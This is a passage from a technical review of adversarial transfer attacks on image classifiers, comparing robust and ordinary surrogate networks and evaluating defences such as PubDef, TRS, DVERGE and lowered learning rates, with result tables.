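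| Attack | Target | From ResNet-50 | From ConvNeXt-B | From ViT-B | From Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | ResNet-50 | (32.2) | 6.8 | 7.4 | 7.0 |
| PGD | ConvNeXt-B | 1.4 | (14.2) | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| PGD | ViT-B | 8.4 | 7.4 | (42.0) | 13.6 |
| PGD | Swin-B | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5.4 | (32.4) |
| OPS | ResNet-50 | (13.4) | 8.8 | 6.8 | 8.2 |
| OPS | ConvNeXt-B | 0.8 | (4.4) | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| OPS | ViT-B | 9.0 | 9.6 | (17.4) | 13.8 |
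| OPS | Swin-B | 3.2 | 4.6 | 3.6 | (8.4) |

PGD examples crafted on an undefended ResNet-50 fooled the robust ResNet-50 on only 0.4% of images. Examples crafted on the three robust surrogates fooled it on about 7%, although none of these surrogates shared the target's architecture.

For each target, the best transfer attack in the table succeeds between 15% and 33% as often as white-box PGD. ConvNeXt-B is the hardest target for both kinds of attack and ViT-B is the easiest, so much of the variation in transfer reflects how robust each target is. The true gap between transfer and white-box attacks is probably wider, because ten-step PGD is weaker than AutoAttack.

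PGD transferred between robust networks at an average rate of 5.8%, and OPS at 5.9%. Between undefended networks at the same budget, OPS had transferred five times as often as PGD. Wang, Zheng and colleagues infer that transfer between robust networks comes more from their shared sensitivity than from attack design.

However, OPS is much weaker than PGD in the white-box setting, where it fools the robust ResNet-50 surrogate on 13.4% of images, compared with 32.2% for PGD. Since the two attacks have the same transfer rate, a far larger share of OPS's success transfers. Averaging over random transformations still seems to reduce overfitting to the surrogate, but at this budget it also weakens the attack enough to roughly cancel that benefit.

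With a budget of 16/255, OPS overtakes PGD, averaging 48.5% compared with 37.2%. The gap between transfer and white-box attacks also narrows considerably. The table compares the best transfer result for each target, from either attack, with white-box PGD.

| Target | White-box PGD at 16/255 (%) | Best transfer at 16/255 (%) | Transfer as a share of white-box (%) | The same share at 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
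| ResNet-50 | 88.2 | 58.6 | 66 | 27 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 63.0 | 29.0 | 46 | 15 |
| ViT-B | 95.2 | 75.2 | 79 | 33 |
| Swin-B | 92.4 | 56.8 | 61 | 17 |

The narrowing is partly due to the 100% ceiling on white-box success and partly due to damage to the image. But the choice of surrogate still matters at large budgets. In tests by Djilani and colleagues, no query-free attack using an undefended surrogate passed 21% success against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, even at this budget.

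Transfer attacks can come much closer to white-box success when the two defended networks are closely related. Wang, Zheng and colleagues also attacked a vision-language model that answers questions about pictures, varying only its image encoder between tests. Two of the encoders, FARE and SimCLIP, are versions of the same CLIP network, adversarially fine-tuned by similar methods. At 4/255, perturbations computed with FARE succeeded against SimCLIP on 11.6% of questions, compared with 12.8% for a direct attack. In the other direction, the figures were 11.8% and 13.8%. Perturbations from either encoder succeeded only about half as often against TeCoA, a CLIP encoder with a different kind of adversarial fine-tuning. If a company fine-tunes a public robust model, attackers may therefore be able to use the public model as a surrogate almost as effectively as the company's own weights.

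### The conflict over undefended targets

Studies agree that robust surrogates help against robust targets, but they disagree about undefended ones. Djilani et al. and Fenaux et al. found robust surrogates much worse against undefended targets. *Defense That Attacks* reports the opposite, as do Wang, Zheng et al. in one test.

*Defense That Attacks* adversarially trained 36 networks on ImageNet, then computed attacks on four small architectures and tested them on eight larger ones, with ordinary and robust versions of each. Its attack, MIG, combines momentum with integrated gradients, which average the gradient over a series of images that brighten from black to the original picture.

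The table compares results on undefended targets. The figures for Fenaux and colleagues and *Defense That Attacks* are percentage points of accuracy lost, and the others are success rates, so figures can only be compared within a row.

| Study | Attack | Dataset and budget | Ordinary surrogate | Robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenaux and colleagues | Average of nine | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 71.4 | 19.3 |
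| Fenaux and colleagues | Average of nine | ImageNet, 4/255 | 33.3 | 7.1 |
| Djilani and colleagues | MI-FGSM | ImageNet, 4/255 | 51.6 | 16.0 |
| Wang, Zheng and colleagues | PGD | ImageNet, 16/255 | 6.2 | 78.3 |
| *Defense That Attacks* | MIG | ImageNet, 16/255 | 45.4 | 51.7 |

(Wang, Zheng and colleagues give 78.5% for the robust surrogate, but that average includes a fourth target. On the three targets that both surrogates attacked, it is 78.3%.)

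On ImageNet, attacks transfer better from ordinary surrogates at a perturbation budget of 4/255 and from robust surrogates at 16/255, so the budget is an obvious explanation for the difference. A robust surrogate directs the attack at robust features. Ordinary networks also use these features, but changing them takes a larger perturbation.

Other results from Wang, Zheng and colleagues fit this explanation. PGD examples made on a robust ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 5.6% of images at a budget of 4/255. At 16/255, PGD examples made on a robust Swin-B fooled the same target on 79.0%. When the surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50, the same increase in budget raised PGD's average success on other undefended networks only from 2.8% to 6.2%. The two robust surrogates have different architectures, but that is unlikely to account for the rise from 5.6% to 79.0%.

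The studies differ in more than budget. The 78.3% came from a robust Swin-B and the 6.2% from an ordinary ResNet-50, so the surrogates differed in architecture as well as training. Plain PGD also overfits badly to ordinary surrogates, which makes the ordinary ResNet-50 a weak baseline. At 16/255, OPS from an ordinary ConvNeXt-B reached 95.5%, so a robust surrogate is not necessarily the best choice even at that budget.

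The networks in *Defense That Attacks* had only mild adversarial training, at a budget of 2/255. Earlier results showed that mild robustness helps surrogates against ordinary targets, while strong robustness does not. The surrogates in the other studies came from RobustBench and were mostly much more robust. This difference could explain why *Defense That Attacks* disagrees with Djilani and colleagues, but not the result for the robust Swin-B, which also came from RobustBench.

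The surrogate's similarity to the target may also matter. In *Defense That Attacks*, the ordinary surrogate did better in 5 of the 32 pairings with undefended targets, and three of those five paired models from the same family, such as DenseNet-121 attacking DenseNet-201. The ordinary WideResNet-101-2 and ResNet-50 that Djilani and colleagues used are also closely related, which would favour the ordinary surrogate.

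The budget probably explains much of the conflict, but none of the studies varied it while holding everything else fixed. Djilani and colleagues came closest, raising the budget to 16/255 for ordinary surrogates but reporting robust ones only at 4/255. Repeating their robust-surrogate experiment at 16/255 would test this explanation directly.

*Defense That Attacks* reports that robust surrogates produce much stronger attacks than ordinary ones against its robust targets. The eight targets averaged 64.3% accuracy on clean images, 48.1% under attacks from ordinary surrogates and 13.2% under attacks from robust ones. These targets were weakly defended, though. White-box PGD reduced their average accuracy to 10.1% with a budget of only 5/255, less than a third of the transfer attack's budget.

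At 16/255, these results would also change the game that Fenaux and colleagues describe. The robust surrogate is better on average against both kinds of target, so the attacker doesn't need to know which kind the defender uses, and keeping it secret doesn't help the defender. A defender facing only this attack would do better with the undefended networks, which kept 26.6% accuracy.

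## Defences designed against transfer attacks

Transfer attacks work best when the surrogate resembles the target, so a defender can try to build a target unlike any network attackers are likely to have. The most successful defence of this kind resists transfer attacks very well and loses almost no clean accuracy, but white-box attacks still reduce its accuracy to zero.

### Training against public models

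In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who downloads public classifiers, runs published attack algorithms on them and submits the resulting images to the target. They assume that the attacker can't train or fine-tune a network or run query attacks. They argue that ruling out query attacks suits tasks such as authentication, where one failed attempt exposes the attacker, and systems with a separate defence against queries.

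With a fixed list of public models and algorithms, the attacker has a limited number of options. The defender can compute the perturbations in advance and train on them:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta,x,y) + \sum_i \pi_i\, L(\theta, x^{adv}_i, y)\right],$$

where $x^{adv}_i$ comes from the $i$-th pairing of a public model with an algorithm, and $\pi_i$ is the weight given to that pairing. Unlike in ordinary adversarial training, these perturbations stay fixed while the weights $\theta$ change, so the network only has to handle a few specific perturbations of each image. Ensemble adversarial training, described earlier, mixed such perturbations with ones from the network in training.

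In a small test with PGD on four public models, the team trained four targets, each against one of the models. If attacker and defender both choose as well as possible among their four options, the expected accuracy is 73.0%. A single target trained against all four models did much better, with 90.4% to 96.3% accuracy against each.

Training against every public model would take too much computation, so Sitawarin and colleagues group the models by training method. They use four groups for CIFAR-10: ordinary training, adversarial training with a limit on the change to each pixel, adversarial training with a limit on the Euclidean length of the whole change, and training to withstand corruptions such as blur. The defender trains against an arbitrary model from the ordinary group and the most robust model from each of the others. The defender then attacks the new network using every public model,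 and replaces a chosen model if another in its group produces a stronger attack. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet have three groups because few public models for them were adversarially trained with a Euclidean limit.

Accuracy under attack depends heavily on which models are selected. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the strongest transfer attack was 88.6% with this method, but averaged 77.3% with a random model from each group and 62.9% with a random selection that could leave out a group. Omitting the corruption-trained model lowered accuracy by 31.7 percentage points, while omitting the ordinary one lowered it by 5.2. Training against all 24 public models in the study raised accuracy under attack by about one point and lowered clean accuracy by about the same amount.

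The main test combined 11 attack algorithms with the 24 public models, which gives 264 attacks. The table shows accuracy in per cent on clean images and under the most successful of these attacks. The adversarially trained networks are the most robust RobustBench models with the same architecture as PubDef.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
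|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 0.0 | 81.5 | 0.0 | 80.4 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training | 85.3 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 32.8 | 63.0 | 36.2 |
| PubDef | 96.1 | 88.6 | 76.2 | 50.8 | 78.6 | 63.0 |

Only the CIFAR-10 columns allow a fair comparison with adversarial training. The adversarially trained ImageNet network is the ResNet-50 that Salman and colleagues released in 2020, which is also one of the 24 surrogates. Some of the attacks on it therefore used its exact weights and were white-box attacks by the definitions used here. Its score of 36.2% is close to the 34.96% that Djilani and colleagues list for the same network under AutoAttack. The adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network is also among the surrogates. The ImageNet and CIFAR-100 results show the risk of deploying a public network unchanged, but a network trained the same way and kept private would probably have resisted the attacks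 better.

PubDef still has a clear lead on CIFAR-10, where this problem does not arise. The strongest attack fooled it on about 8% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with about 19% for the adversarially trained network. Attacking several public models at once did not help; the best such attack left PubDef with 91.7% accuracy.

White-box PGD with enough steps, however, reduces PubDef's accuracy to 0%. The network is trained to resist the perturbations that public models tend to produce, but other perturbations within the budget still fool it. Square Attack finds many of these without using gradients. With 1,000 queries per image, it reduced PubDef's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, PubDef's accuracy fell to 0.3%, slightly below the 1.8% of an undefended network.

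Sitawarin and colleagues propose stopping query attacks with a separate defence that adds random noise to every input. With the stronger of two noise settings, PubDef kept 79.8% accuracy under Square Attack on CIFAR-10, slightly more than adversarial training with noise. But an otherwise undefended network with the same noise kept 66.2%, so the noise probably works mainly by disrupting the attack's search. A query attack designed for noisy outputs might do considerably better.

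PubDef also resists many attacks it was not trained on. The CIFAR-10 network was trained on four of the 264 attacks, all four using PGD, and the strongest of the other 260 lowered its accuracy by only 1.7 points more than the strongest of those four. On ImageNet the difference was 7.6 points. The PubDef paper suggests that this may be because transferred perturbations occupy a small part of the permitted region. For three CIFAR-10 images, about 15 directions out of 3,072 accounted for 90% of the variation among perturbations from adversarially trained surrogates. Perturbations from ordinary surrogates had little in common, with an average cosine of 0.04, so this does not explain why PubDef resists ordinary surrogates it was not trained against. The explanation does fit the white-box result, since a white-box attacker can search the rest of the region.

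### Ensembles with different weaknesses

Some defenders train the members of an ensemble to have different weaknesses, so that if a perturbation fools one member, the others can outvote it.

The method in *TRS*, described earlier, penalises both similar gradients and large ones. The similarity penalty uses the absolute value of the cosine between two ensemble members' gradients, because minimising the cosine itself would push the gradients in opposite directions and tend to make the members' predictions contradict each other.

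Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, work with features instead of gradients. Suppose $x$ is a picture of a dog and $x_s$ a picture of a ship. For member $i$, they search near the ship for an image that looks like the dog to one of the member's hidden layers:

$$x'_i = \arg\min_{\|z-x_s\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \left\| f_i^{\,l}(z) - f_i^{\,l}(x)\right\|_2^2,$$

where $f_i^{\,l}$ is the output of layer $l$. A person still sees a ship, but member $i$ tends to answer "dog". They then train the other members to label this image "ship". The members take turns, so each learns to rely less on the features that mislead the others.

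On CIFAR-10, this almost eliminated transfer between the members of an ensemble of three small ResNets. Only 3% to 6% of the perturbations that fooled one member at a budget of about 8/255 also fooled another, compared with 60% to 70% under ADP, an earlier method for diversifying ensembles.

A white-box attacker can still target all the members at once. Suppose an ensemble has $N$ members whose loss gradients $g_i$ are perpendicular and all have length $G$. For a small perturbation with a limit $\epsilon$ on its Euclidean length, the attacker can raise the average loss by

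$$\epsilon\left\|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\right\|_2 = \frac{\epsilon\, G}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

With three members, this is 58% of what the attacker could gain against a single network, and with eight it is 35%. Perpendicular gradients therefore help somewhat at very small budgets but are unlikely to stop an attack with several times the budget it needs.

The white-box results fit this estimate. Yang and colleagues call their ensemble's white-box robustness "still quite low". *TRS* reports that PGD with a budget of 0.01 left the DVERGE ensemble with 37.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the TRS ensemble with 50.5%. At 0.02, or about 5/255, accuracy fell to 10.5% and 15.1%, respectively.

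A one-step attack would have given a misleading ranking. Under FGSM with a perturbation budget of 0.02, DVERGE kept 63.8% accuracy, an ensemble trained only for perpendicular gradients kept 56.1%, and TRS kept 44.2%. But PGD reduced the perpendicular-gradient ensemble to 0.0% with a budget of only 0.01.

Sitawarin and colleagues also ran their transfer test on both methods. The table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10, again under the most successful attack.

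| Defence | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| TRS | 90.7 | 30.1 |
| DVERGE | 88.6 | 33.4 |
| Frozen TRS | 86.1 | 49.9 |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 87.6 | 59.6 |
| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9 | 66.7 |
| Adversarial training alone | 85.3 | 68.8 |
| PubDef | 96.1 | 88.6 |

Both ensembles were far more vulnerable to transfer attacks than a single adversarially trained network. Their training makes the members differ from one another but not from an attacker's surrogates. The surrogates in this test also included adversarially trained and corruption-trained networks, whereas the main transfer test in *DVERGE* used ordinary ensembles.

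Frozen TRS, the PubDef team's variant of TRS, addresses this weakness by training one network and penalising similarity between its gradients and those of fixed public models. It kept 49.9% accuracy, better than TRS but well below PubDef. Training on perturbations from the public models thus appears to protect a network more than reducing its gradient alignment with them, probably because iterative attacks soon diverge from the first gradient.

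Yang and colleagues found that combining DVERGE with adversarial training gave better clean accuracy and resistance to transfer attacks than adversarial training alone, but less white-box robustness at larger perturbation budgets. In the table, the combination resists transfer attacks less well than adversarial training alone. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the two studies used different surrogates and the adversarially trained network in the table was the best of its architecture on a leaderboard.

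### Lower learning rates

Zimmer and Karame made networks more resistant to transfer attacks by lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a single ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They attacked it on 1,000 images at 8/255, using the Common Weakness transfer attack described earlier and Square Attack limited to 500 queries.

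| Learning rate | Clean | Transfer attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (default) | 95 | 0 | 26 |
| 0.01 | 93 | 1 | 22 |
| 0.001 | 89 | 31 | 20 |
| 0.0001 | 83 | 48 | 13 |

As the learning rate fell from 0.1 to 0.0001, accuracy under the transfer attack rose from 0% to 48%, but accuracy under the query attack halved and clean accuracy fell by 12 points. Under the paper's formula, an image counts as robust if the attack doesn't change its predicted label, so the 48% may include images that the network mislabelled before the attack, and the gain may be slightly smaller than it looks.

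Neither the published paper nor the extended version reports a white-box attack. The query results give an upper bound on white-box robustness, because an attacker who has the weights can run Square Attack on a private copy. The best white-box attack would leave at most about 26% accuracy at the default rate and 13% at the lowest one. The true figures are probably close to zero, as for other networks with ordinary training. Lowering the rate from the default to the lowest setting therefore halved the upper bound on white-box robustness, even though it sharply increased resistance to transfer.

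The method worked less well on ImageNet. Lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised accuracy under the transfer attack from 11% to 20%, but cut clean accuracy from 69% to 47% and accuracy under the query attack from 34% to 12%.

Splitting the training data had a larger effect than lowering the rate. At the default rate, an ensemble of seven CIFAR-10 networks, all trained on the full dataset, had 0% accuracy under the transfer attack, so different random starting weights gave no protection. When each network trained on a separate portion of the data, the ensemble's accuracy was 63% under the transfer attack, 41% under the query attack and 86% on clean images.

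The ten surrogates for the transfer attack all used default training settings. An attacker who suspected that the target was trained at a low learning rate could train surrogates at that rate too, but Zimmer and Karame did not test this. Networks trained at the same low rate might share weaknesses that ordinary surrogates lack, or each might have its own rough loss surface, in which case matching the rate would help little.

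### A network that is more robust to white-box attacks than to transfer

The mixed network that Djilani and colleagues tested has almost the opposite profile to PubDef. It combines an adversarially trained Swin-L with an ordinary ConvNeXt V2 to recover some of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 58.50%, the second highest among the nine defended ImageNet networks in their study.

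It resists transfer attacks less well than expected from that rank. Six transfer attacks and the BASES hybrid fooled it more often than they fooled networks with standard adversarial training, whose robust accuracy is only 25% to 38%. Djilani and colleagues suggest that perturbations from ordinary surrogates exploit the ordinary half of the mixture. If that half becomes confidently wrong, it can make the combined prediction wrong too.

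The difference is small in absolute terms, since even the best transfer attack from an ordinary surrogate in the earlier comparison succeeded on less than 3% of images. Ranking networks by white-box robustness can put them in the wrong order for robustness to transfer attacks, even though white-box robustness limits the success of every transfer attack. PubDef's results show that resistance to transfer attacks does not limit the success of white-box attacks in the same way.

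### Relying on secret weights

The best argument for defences like PubDef is that many attackers have no access to the target's weights. Sitawarin and colleagues contend that preparing for white-box attackers has made defenders accept an impractical loss of clean accuracy. On ImageNet, PubDef's clean accuracy is 1.8 points below that of the undefended network, compared with 17.4 points for adversarial training. By their estimate, PubDef also takes about half as much computation to train as adversarial training, because the defender computes the perturbations only once. A company that would reject adversarial training because it lowers accuracy would otherwise deploy an undefended network, which has no white-box robustness, so it would lose none by choosing PubDef.

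But PubDef loses all of its robustness if its weights leak. Sitawarin and colleagues warn that attackers can extract weights from software that runs on users' devices, and recommend PubDef only where the weights can stay secret. Yang and colleagues add that attackers can sometimes learn about a model's internals from its outputs alone. By contrast, in the game that Fenaux and colleagues analysed, revealing which network was in use harmed the defender very little, partly because the adversarially trained network was fairly robust to attacks from either surrogate.

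An attacker may not need PubDef's weights, because its code and the models it trains against are public. With enough data and computing power, the attacker could train a similar network and attack that. This network's remaining weaknesses might resemble the target's, just as adversarially trained networks share weaknesses with one another. The main PubDef test excludes this attacker by assumption, although Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a private surrogate could bypass the defence. The 88.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 therefore applies only to surrogates like the 24 they tested. New kinds of public model could also weaken the defence until the defender retrains, since leaving just one existing group of models out of training lowered accuracy by up to 31.7 points.
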